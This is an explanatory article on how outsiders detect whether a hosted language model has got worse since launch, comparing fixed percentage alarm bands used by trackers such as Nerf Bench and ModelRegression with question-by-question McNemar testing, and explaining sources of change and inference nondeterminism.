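# Has a hosted language model got worse since launch? Repeated benchmarking and the choice of alarm threshold

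## How a hosted model can change after release, and how outsiders check

A hosted model is a language model that runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. They have no copy of the model, so they cannot inspect it for changes. Providers alter hosted models after release, sometimes without notice, and users often say that a model has got worse. Outsiders can test that claim by running a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, at release and again in the following weeks. A lasting fall in measured performance is a regression, but testers disagree about how large the fall must be to count.

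In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) described, from a developer's perspective, a pattern in which people agree for a week or two that a new model is incredible and then start complaining. Some users suspect the company of cutting costs. Others reply that nothing has changed and that people are only now noticing limits that were always there.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. By 15 September praise had turned into complaints of *jiangzhi*, roughly "dumbing down", according to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be the worst hit, and many said that OpenAI was passing their requests to a weaker model.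 Users elsewhere had more trouble connecting. The article attributed much of this to a shortage of computing power, but it cited forum posts as evidence and gave no measurements.

OpenAI had by then confirmed part of the story. On 12 September Tibo, who leads its coding tool Codex, listed three faults that his team had found with users' help, according to *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), from the Chinese portal 新浪网. Some "skills", reusable instructions written for earlier models, were firing too often and could keep Astra from checking its own work. An optional experiment in managing the conversation's context could make it stop early or reply to old messages, and had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some wrongly configured engines were also giving measurably worse results on the share of traffic they handled. His list did not include deliberate rerouting to a weaker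 model. 凤凰网 added that an app update on 15 September eased the problem for some users but did not end it.

Not everyone who disliked Astra thought it had changed. On 7 September the programmer Armin Ronacher described letting it run a software project by itself for 35 hours, which used about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and produced nothing of value. He blamed the way OpenAI had trained the model. Running a benchmark twice cannot test this kind of complaint, because a model that was poor at launch and is equally poor a month later shows no drop in score.

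### What can change behind an unchanged name

The most drastic change is to the weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. A provider can change the weights and keep the model's name if the name is an alias, a label that points to whichever version is current. In 2023 the name "gpt-4" was an alias, and OpenAI let API customers ask for the dated version "gpt-4-0314" instead. A user in the developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes OpenAI's reason, which was that even after a good update "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". Anthropic's *Models overview* described a similar arrangement in 2025, with aliases typically moving to a new version within a week of its release.

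A provider can also keep the same weights but store them less precisely, which is called quantization. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16, for example, halves the memory the weights take up and can reduce accuracy somewhat. Quantization is one of the things users may mean when they accuse a company of cutting costs.

A vendor can also change a model's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how many tokens the model uses to think before it answers. Tessl (2026) reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in its coding tool Claude Code from high to medium to cut delays, then reversed the change after users objected. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, objects that the seller controls this setting and the buyer cannot see it. He points out that since February 2026 Claude Code has by default let the model determine how long it thinks, and has hidden the reasoning.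 A customer who gets a worse answer therefore has little way of telling whether the model thought for less time.

Providers can also change the system prompt or the harness without changing the model itself. The system prompt is standing text that the provider places before the user's words. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, found that it hurt coding, and withdrew it four days later. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and context. In one harness, Claude Code, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier thinking for part of that spring.

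Routing decides which model receives a request. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its routing system failed for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI's GPT-5 stumbles, users beg for GPT-4o return*. That same month, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. The bug affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at the start of the month and 16% at the peak, according to Learn Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of the company's account.

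Customers who want stability ask for a dated, or pinned, version. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the model behind each full model ID will not change for as long as the ID exists. The promise still holds, although IDs have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation. It does not cover aliases, and even for full IDs it guarantees less than it seems to.

| What might change | Does a dated version hold it fixed? |
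|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
| Quantization | Hard to say: a provider might count the same weights at lower precision as the same model, and outsiders cannot look |
| Reasoning effort | No. API users can often set it themselves; app users may get whatever the current default is |
| System prompt | No. API users write their own instructions; app users get the provider's |
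| Harness | No. The user has to freeze the harness version separately |
| Routing | Mostly, for direct API requests; an app that picks the model for the user gives no such assurance |
| Bugs | No |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that all three causes of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 lay in the product, and that neither the API nor the weights had changed. Someone testing the same model by its pinned name through the API during those weeks should therefore have found no decline. Someone testing through Claude Code might have found one, but could not have told from the score alone whether the model or the harness was at fault.

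### The basic check

The procedure itself is simple.

1. Choose a fixed set of questions, the panel, with answers that a program or a person can mark the same way every time. Questions that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, are of little use for spotting a small change.
2. Put them to the model on launch day or as soon afterwards as possible. Nobody can go back later and measure the model as it was, unless the provider still offers the old version.
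3. Store the score, which becomes the launch-day baseline. Store the answers too, with the date, the exact model name, the prompts and the settings.
4. Ask the same questions again on a schedule, daily or weekly, and change nothing on the tester's side.
5. Compare each new score with the baseline, and apply a rule chosen beforehand to decide whether the difference is a regression.

A tracker is a project that repeatedly benchmarks a hosted model and publishes the scores. Trackers often describe themselves as provider-independent, and how true this is depends on three facts.

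If the provider writes the benchmark questions, it can pick tasks on which its model does well. Public benchmarks avoid that problem, but Maier argues that their questions are too easy to recognize to reveal changes in a hosted model after release. Outsiders can't easily test his claim. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of recognition but doesn't remove it, because every question still has to pass through the provider's computers.

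A tester who buys access like any other customer is more likely to measure what customers receive than one who relies on a special account from the provider. Paying for access also means the provider cannot end the project by withdrawing its support.

It also matters who holds the data. If the tester publishes the raw answers, other people can mark them again and look for mistakes. A provider's launch table usually doesn't allow this. Maier's example is the table that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, which compares the new model with Opus 5 on nine benchmarks. Anthropic produced both columns. It said it had tested at maximum effort, but by Maier's reading it did not say which effort level it had used for the Opus 5 figures. On one science benchmark the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%, and without that detail a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from the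 model and how much from the setting. Maier says he found an omission and no evidence of deceit.

Providers can also change launch scores after publishing them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that, on the day OpenAI announced Astra, archived copies of its post showed a hallucination rate (how often the model states falsehoods) of 4.2% until at least 3:11 p.m. By 5:20 p.m., that figure and four others had changed. A spokesperson replied that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That explanation is reasonable, and it is also a good reason for outsiders to measure their own baseline with their own software instead of copying the provider's.

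### From prediction services to language models

The method is older than today's chatbots. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) applied it to commercial prediction services for narrow jobs such as recognizing speech, reading the emotion in a face or judging whether a review was favourable. They tested three services on each of twelve datasets in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy rose or fell by more than 1% in 12 of the 36 pairings. Amazon's review-reading service improved on three datasets and got worse on a fourth. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7% on recordings of spoken digits, partly because the 2021 version more often mistook "four" for "five". To find such patterns, the researchers compared tables showing which answers each service confused with which. Because every query cost money, they also devised a way of choosing queries that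 needed up to 90% fewer.

Chen and colleagues could attribute any change to the provider because the test data had stayed the same. That inference is less safe with language models, which usually generate words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in the morning and incorrectly in the afternoon. A 1% cut-off would flag many chance differences as well as real changes, so anyone tracking a model has to know how much its scores vary by chance.

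### Measuring a fall

Suppose a tracker asks a model a panel of 200 questions, once each. At launch the model gets 120 right, so its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, is 60%. A month later it gets 108 right, or 54%. Its accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points, which is 10 percent of its original value. Sources often write "%" for both measures, which makes them easy to confuse. IBM's researchers got their 7% by subtracting one accuracy from the other, so it is a fall in percentage points.

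The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For a single run, a common estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here, with 60% accuracy on 200 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a larger standard error, about 4.9 points, because both scores vary by chance. A fall of 6 points is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference.

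A false alarm is a reported regression when the model has not got worse. If this tracker reports a regression whenever the score falls by 6 points or more, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm in more than one in ten comparisons. A missed change is a real decline that the tracker fails to report. Suppose the model's true accuracy has dropped to 54%, but by chance it answers 115 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 57.5%, only 2.5 points lower than before, so the tracker doesn't report a regression.

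Raising the threshold, the size of fall at which the tracker declares a regression, makes false alarms rarer but missed changes more common. The minimum detectable effect, which measures the test's sensitivity, is the smallest real fall that the test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. To hold false alarms to 5% of comparisons, the tracker in the example must set its threshold at about 8 points (1.645 standard errors). For an 80% chance of detection, the real fall must be about 4 points larger than the threshold (0.84 standard errors). The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 12 points, twice the fall that was the original concern. Halving it takes four times as many answers, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. LiveNerf, the tracker that NinjaHawk runs, reduced it to about 6.6 points by pooling ten days of answers.

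These calculations somewhat overstate the noise, because the formula treats each run as a fresh draw of questions. A tracker reuses the same questions, and a question that the model always gets right adds no noise. The size of the overstatement depends on the panel of questions.

There are three main ways to decide when to declare a regression. The simplest is to set a fixed band around the launch score and declare a regression whenever a later score falls below it, as the tracker Nerf Bench does at 10 percent. The second, which LiveNerf uses, is to measure the tracker's own noise first and declare a regression only when a statistical test shows that chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The third is to monitor the outputs instead of the score, looking for shifts in length, wording or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

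## A fixed band around the launch score: Nerf Bench and the 10 percent rule

In video-game slang, to "nerf" something is to weaken it in an update, and users apply the word to models that seem to have got worse. Nerf Bench, the tracker with the 10 percent band, began in October 2026. It belongs to BridgeBench, a coding benchmark from the company BridgeMind.

BridgeMind sells tools for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and AI agents write it. Product Hunt's profile of its founder and chief executive, *Matthew Miller*, mentions four products. The software-directory entry *BridgeMind* describes them: BridgeCode writes software from the command line, BridgeVoice takes dictation, BridgeMCP connects agents from different coding tools to shared projects, and BridgeSpace is a workspace for running agents. According to BridgeMind's launch text, *BridgeSpace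 3*, the third version of the workspace can run Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor side by side, with up to 16 agents at once.

BridgeMind's products depend on other companies' models, so it has good reason to want to know if one of them gets worse. But its BridgeCode product also does some of the same work as the providers' coding tools, and Miller's profile advertises more than 54,000 followers on YouTube and 23,000 on X, for whom a model's sudden decline makes more interesting content than a steady score.

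### How the rule works

1. On launch day BridgeBench runs its tasks on the new model. The result, whatever it is, becomes 100% "power".
2. BridgeBench expresses each later run as a percentage of that first result.
3. Anything from 90% to 110% counts as normal variation.
4. A single result outside the band is not enough. Two in a row count as a real change.
5. The fall must also be broad. If one task accounts for most of it, BridgeBench does not treat it as a regression.

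The tasks and the detailed results stay private.

Because the band is a percentage of the launch result, it is wider in percentage points for models that launched with higher scores. Considering only task scores for now, and not the other components of power, a model that launched at 90% can drop 9 points, to 81%, before it reaches the lower edge, while one that launched at 30% can drop only 3. The stronger model would by then be making almost twice as many mistakes as at launch (19% instead of 10%), and its users might reasonably say that it had got worse. A model that launched above 91% can never score high enough to cross the upper edge.

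Requiring two results in a row filters out brief faults, like GPT-5's routing failure in August 2025. It also delays the alarm until a second run, even when the decline is severe and permanent.

The breadth condition is harder to defend, because real changes can be narrow. The fall that Chen and colleagues found in IBM's speech service occurred partly because the service mistook one spoken digit for another. Anyone applying a rule that ignores narrow falls could dismiss such a change as a quirk of one task. The rule also needs a numerical definition of "broad", fixed beforehand, or whoever runs the benchmark can decide what counts as broad after seeing the results.

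### An earlier claim, without the rule

In April 2026, six months before Nerf Bench existed, BridgeMind posted on X that Claude Opus 4.6 "is nerfed". Okoth (2026) reported in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* that the model's accuracy on BridgeBench's hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in about a week, which took it from second place to tenth. BridgeMind presented this as proof of "reduced reasoning levels".

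The computer scientist Paul Calcraft looked at the data and called the claim "incredibly bad science". The first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the 6 tasks that both runs shared, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single extra fabrication. BridgeMind had not repeated the tasks to see how much the answers varied. (The earlier result for the same 6 tasks appears as both 83.3% and 87.6%, presumably because the two figures measure slightly different things. Okoth does not explain the gap.)

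Nerf Bench's later rule would have stopped this announcement, at least for a while. The headline fall was 15 points, or 18 percent of the first score, which is well outside a 10 percent band. But it rested on one retest, and the rule would have required another before declaring anything. On the shared tasks, the score fell by only about 2.5 percent, well inside the band, and mostly in one task.

They would not have corrected the underlying mistake. A band only works if the panel of tasks stays the same, and the scores being compared came from two different sets. If the 24 added tasks were harder, scores from a second run on all 30 would probably also have been low across many tasks. The model would then have met every condition for a regression without having changed.

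Calcraft could find the error because he could see how many tasks each run contained and how the model had done on the shared ones. Nerf Bench keeps that information private, so an outsider could not do the same check on its results.

### The case for a fixed band

A reader can understand "Power is at 86%, and anything under 90% twice running is a regression" without knowing about standard errors, and can check the verdict against the published figure. Because each model is measured against its own launch score, weak and strong models can also share a chart.

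Setting the band in advance limits the tester's freedom to pick a conclusion. The tester cannot call a 4 percent drop a serious decline when people are already angry with the provider, or dismiss a 15 percent drop when they are not. But a tester who keeps the 10 percent figure and changes the tasks or the definition of "broad" regains most of that freedom.

A fixed band is also useful because, with enough answers, almost any difference will pass a statistical test. If a model with 60% accuracy answered 100,000 questions at launch and 100,000 a month later, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 percentage points. A real fall of half a point would look convincing, but few users would notice it or change their plans because of it. A fixed band makes the tester decide beforehand how large a fall matters, which depends on users' needs rather than on statistics.

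The band is not based on any measure of the noise. Ten percent may be many times the chance variation on one panel and less than the chance variation on another, so the same verdict can rest on strong evidence or on almost none. The phrase "normal variation" suggests that somebody measured how much an unchanged model varies, but the band is the same round number for every model.

Nerf Bench also keeps its tasks private, which is a separate choice from using the band. A provider can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by collecting them from the web, and so keep the score up while other abilities decline. This is much harder with unpublished tasks. The drawback, as Calcraft's check shows, is that readers have to trust BridgeMind to have run the comparison properly.

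### What goes into "power"

Power combines task performance with the number of tokens used and the cost, so it falls when the model uses more tokens, even if the model gets the same share of tasks right.

A model that solves the same tasks as before but needs twice as many tokens has become slower and, for customers who pay by the token, more expensive. Those customers would call that a decline, but an accuracy score would not show it.

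A problem arises when the parts move in opposite directions. Suppose a provider lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money. The model then uses fewer tokens and each task costs less, and both changes raise power. If accuracy falls at the same time, the savings can hide some or all of the loss. This is an inference from what the index contains, and nobody has shown it happening on Nerf Bench. How much of the loss is hidden depends on the weights BridgeBench gives the three parts and the formula that combines them.

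A simple version shows how much the weights matter. Let *w* be the weight on accuracy, and let tokens and cost share the rest. Assume that cost rises and falls with tokens, and that each part is a ratio to its launch value, turned round for tokens so that fewer is better:

power = *w* × (accuracy now ÷ accuracy at launch) + (1 − *w*) × (tokens at launch ÷ tokens now)

If the model uses 20% fewer tokens than at launch, the token ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The weights in this table are invented for illustration.

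| Weight on accuracy | Power if accuracy falls from 60% to 54% | Accuracy at which power reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 54% |
| 90% | 93.5% | about 52% |
| 80% | 97% | about 49% |
| 60% | 104% | 40% |

In the last row, a model that has lost a tenth of its accuracy appears to have improved. Its accuracy would have to fall by a third before it reached the edge of the band.

This scenario is plausible. Okoth cites an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions which found that reasoning depth had dropped by roughly 67% by late February 2026. If a model's token use fell by that much, the token ratio in this formula would triple. BridgeMind itself suspected reduced reasoning in April, so an index of this kind could be least sensitive to the change that most worried its makers.

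The same formula can also raise a false alarm. With a 60% weight on accuracy, a model that used 40% more tokens and answered just as well would have a power of about 89%. Two such results would put it outside the band, even though the provider might have made it think longer to improve its answers. If cost is measured in money, a price cut would raise power without any change to the model.

BridgeBench could avoid the first problem by capping the token and cost parts at their launch values, so that savings never offset lost accuracy. A simpler solution is to report the measures separately, as NinjaHawk does in LiveNerf. The median number of output tokens has its own column next to accuracy, so a reader can see whether one has changed without the other.

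### Grades of severity

The tracker ModelRegression also uses fixed percentages, but it has three. It runs 30 tests on each model every day at 3 a.m. US Eastern time, according to HackingDave in *ModelRegression.com*. It classes a fall of more than 5% as a minor regression, more than 10% as moderate and more than 20% as major.

ModelRegression's tests cover ten categories of coding work, with three tests in each, from fixing memory leaks to following a required format. Each test gets a score from 0 to 100. Some scores come from running the code or matching an exact answer, while Claude Sonnet marks the more subjective tests. ModelRegression averages the three scores in each category, then averages the ten category scores to get a composite. It compares new results with a rolling window of earlier runs, so its reference point moves, unlike Nerf Bench's launch-day score.

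| | Nerf Bench | ModelRegression |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Launch-day run | Rolling window of earlier runs |
| Alarm | Below 90% or above 110% | Falls of more than 5%, 10% and 20% |
| Second result needed | Yes | Not part of the stated rule |
| Must be broad | Yes | Not part of the stated rule |
| What it measures | Task performance, tokens and cost | Test scores |
| Tasks and results | Private | Prompts, outputs and scores are public |

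Grades let readers choose their own threshold, which a single alarm does not. Someone who uses a model for casual scripts might ignore anything below "major", while a company with a product built on it might investigate every "minor" result. Publishing the prompts and outputs also lets other people find mistakes of the kind Calcraft found, but it makes it easier to train models on the tasks.

ModelRegression scores a failed call or a timeout as 0 instead of leaving it out, which makes its regression grades easier to trigger. If all 30 tests normally score about the same, each contributes about 3.3 percent of the composite. When the tracker compares a single day's composite with earlier runs, two timeouts are then enough for a minor regression, four for a moderate one and seven for a major one, even if the other answers are as good as before.

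Counting failures has some merit, because a developer whose request times out has received nothing useful. HackingDave similarly tests the models through the providers' own command-line tools to measure what developers actually use. The tracker checks that each service is working before a run begins and keeps a separate record of outages. But a fault that starts during a run can still lower the score, and a reader who sees only the grade may mistake an overloaded server for a weaker model.

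Starlog's *ModelRegression*, a review of the project, objects that the project applies its percentages without testing for statistical significance. The review argues that chance alone could produce a 7% drop, and it recommends running each test several times and flagging only drops larger than the measured uncertainty. It gives no data for the 7% figure, so it does not establish how often ModelRegression raises false alarms. The objection to the rule still holds, because "minor", "moderate" and "major" describe only the size of a drop. A 25% drop on one bad morning is labelled "major" even if there is little evidence that it will last.

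## A statistical test in place of a fixed percentage: comparing answers question by question

Instead of using a fixed percentage, a tracker can calculate how often a model that had not got worse would show a fall at least as large as the one observed. It reports a decline only if that would almost never happen, so a small drop can be enough, while one that looks bad may go unreported. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues developed a test of this kind at Amazon and published it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

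The paper is for engineers who make models cheaper to run, for example by quantizing them, and need to know whether the cheaper version is less accurate. Most published work on such methods gives the two average scores and leaves readers to judge the difference. Someone comparing a hosted model with how it performed at launch has much the same problem and can use the same test, though with some extra difficulties.

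### Two runs on the same questions

The standard-error formula applied to the 200-question panel overstates the noise because it treats the two scores as independent. If the panel happens to contain many hard questions, both scores are low, and this effect cancels when the tracker subtracts one score from the other.

The statistician Quinn McNemar described the problem in 1947. It also arises in medicine, when doctors test the same patients before and after a treatment. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from comparing models question by question "free", since it needs no extra data.

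Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance test if the tester treats their scores as independent. Comparing them problem by problem reduces that to 8 points for a typical pair of models. The reduction can be larger for two versions of one model, which usually agree on more questions than two different models do. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when a model has 50% accuracy and its results change on 10% of questions, the formula for independent scores gives a standard error about 2.2 times too large.

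### Counting the flips

Suppose a panel has 1,000 questions. The model gets 512 right at launch and 488 right a month later. Sorting the questions by whether the model got them right each time gives four groups.

| | Right at launch | Wrong at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Right now** | d = 450 | c = 38 |
| **Wrong now** | b = 62 | a = 450 |

The launch accuracy is (b + d)/N, where N is the number of questions, and the current accuracy is (c + d)/N. Accuracy has therefore fallen by (b − c)/N, which is 24/1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. The 900 questions in groups a and d have no effect on this difference, which depends only on the flips, the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

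If the model's accuracy has not changed, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The number b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which statisticians call a binomial distribution with probability one half. The p-value is the chance of getting b or more heads:

p = [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] ÷ 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 62 or more heads in 100 tosses, p is about 0.01. A tracker that reports a regression whenever p is below 0.05 would report one here.

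The independent formula leads to a different conclusion from the same data. It puts the standard error at about 2.2 points, so a fall of 2.4 points is barely more than one standard error, and p is about 0.14. A tracker using this formula would not report a decline. A tracker using Nerf Bench's band would not report one either if the band applied to accuracy alone, because the score has fallen by only 4.7 percent of its launch value.

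Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. McNemar's original version computes (b − c)²/(b + c), here 5.76, compares it with an approximate distribution, and tests for a change in either direction. The one-sided version tests only for a fall, which halves the p-value whenever the score has gone down. That is fair if the tester decided before seeing the results to test only for a fall.

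The same fall in score can be strong or weak evidence that the model has got worse, depending on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each row below describes a fall of 2.4 points on 1,000 questions.

| Flips | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0 | less than 0.000001 |
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 0.05 |
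| 300 | 162 | 138 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 262 | 238 | 0.15 |

The last row roughly matches the assumption behind the independent formula. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and its first and second answers were independent, half of the answers would flip.

When accuracy has not changed, the standard error of the difference is √(f/N), where f is the share of answers that flip and N is the number of questions. For the 200-question panel, the minimum detectable effect would fall from about 12 points to about 5.6 if 10% of answers flipped, and to about 7.9 if 20% did.

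### Why an unchanged model flips

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The computer returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

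A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and this changes the rounding in each customer's answer. The difference usually has no effect on the text. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding error can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the new choice.

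Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. A speed test that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the rewritten calculations. The method also works only within one type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), so a provider with a mixture of hardware could still return different answers.

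A small numerical error has more chances to grow when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 9 percentage points on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Doing the arithmetic in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

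The rounding still matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured its effect on token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What the test caught

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on versions of openly available models from Meta and Mistral. They used 25,282 questions from six benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction-following. They used only 20,282 of these for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, excluding the mathematics benchmark because a fault in reading the answers put even the original model's score near zero.

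The first four comparisons, all on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, involved changes that should do no harm: repeating the same run, switching to different serving software, using one chip instead of eight, and moving to an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped. In the plain repeat, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. The test flagged none of the four comparisons.

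They then tried changes that might do harm, such as storing the cache (the model's working record of the text so far) in FP8, an 8-bit format. Accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model fell by 0.79 percentage points, with 1,241 answers changing from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in that direction would occur about twice in 100,000 tries.

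| Model and change | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped | p (all questions together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same run repeated | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8B, older chips | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8B, FP8 weights | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8B, FP8 cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | less than 0.000001 |
| 70B, FP8 cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

For comparison, Kübler and colleagues applied two fixed rules. One counts a model as degraded if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, the other if at least 5% of its answers flip. Both figures come from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), which reported that quantized models usually scored within 2% of the originals while 5% or more of their answers flipped, but did not propose the figures as rules. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are "loosely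 defined". The 2-point rule would have missed every fall in the table, including the one caused by 4-bit weights.

The 5% rule catches the FP8 cache on the 8-billion model, but it also flags the version with FP8 weights, which had almost as many flips and no loss of accuracy (1,095 answers got worse and 1,106 got better). The number of flips measures how much the answers have changed; whether they got worse depends on the imbalance between b and c. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) also separates answers that got worse ("drops") from those that got better ("leapfrogs"), and applies this split to coding and tool use as well.

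A damaged model can gain about as many right answers as it loses, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues found an explanation in multiple-choice tests. A model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more often. When they stored a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 4 bits, 5% of its right answers changed, compared with 13% of its wrong ones. With four options, somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, which roughly offsets the right answers lost.

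They also found that quantized models with many flips did noticeably worse in open-ended conversation, even when their multiple-choice scores had held up. So the FP8 weights in the table may have made the model worse in ways that these six benchmarks don't measure. A tracker that uses McNemar's test can only detect losses in the abilities its panel tests.

The evidence that the 70-billion model got worse is only suggestive. Kübler and colleagues say in their abstract that their tests let them "confidently" attribute falls of 0.3% to real degradation. This model lost 453 correct answers and gained 395, and treating all the questions as one set gave a p-value of 0.025. But the researchers ran three versions of the test on each model and counted a degradation if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05. Another version gave 0.076. To guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5% across three tests, the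 smallest p-value has to be below about 0.017. An independent repeat with fresh questions would be more useful than a more precise p-value.

The experiments also revealed an unexpected fault. The 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 18% instead of 57%. A spot check with other software showed a much smaller loss, which suggested that the bug was in the serving program and not in the compressed model. A 39-point drop is obvious without a statistical test, but hosted models run on the same kind of software and could have similar bugs.

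### Several benchmarks, one verdict

If a tracker tests six benchmarks separately and reports a regression whenever any p-value is below 0.05, it can raise a false alarm in about a quarter of comparisons even though the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results into a single decision.

The pooled test adds up b and c across all the benchmarks, as if they were one benchmark. Every question counts equally, so large benchmarks dominate the result. The test works best when a model has got slightly worse at everything. If it has got worse at only one thing, the balanced flips from the other benchmarks make the decline harder to detect.

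The largest-drop test is based on the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a fall. For each benchmark, the tester calculates how many standard errors b/(b + c) lies above one half, and keeps the highest value. The tester then simulates thousands of unchanged models by tossing a fair coin for every flip on every benchmark, and counts how often a simulated model's highest value is at least as large as the observed one. This accounts for the worst of six results looking bad by luck alone.

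One version of the 8-billion-parameter model, with weights stored as 8-bit integers, shows why this is useful. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points (pooled p = 0.21), but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. On a single benchmark, a split at least that unfavourable has a probability of about 0.004 by chance. The largest-drop test, which allows for choosing among six benchmarks, gives p = 0.014. This fall would not count under BridgeBench's rule that a fall must be broad.

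Fisher's method combines the separate p-values. The tester adds up their natural logarithms, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Two benchmarks with p-values of 0.08, neither convincing alone, give a combined p of about 0.04. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was best at detecting a uniform decline, and the largest-drop test was best at detecting a decline on one benchmark. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

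Kübler and colleagues suggest raising the alarm if any of the three tests detects a regression. In theory that allows false alarms in up to 15% of comparisons when each test uses a 5% cut-off, though the rate was lower in their simulations. Anyone who prefers to rely on one test should name it before the first comparison, because choosing afterwards gives them three chances to find a regression.

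### Why a fixed percentage does not travel

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of questions and the share of answers that flip, which both vary between benchmarks. A fall of 0.79 points across all 25,282 questions was about four standard errors. The same fall would have been about one standard error on MuSR, the smallest of the larger reasoning benchmarks, with 756 questions.

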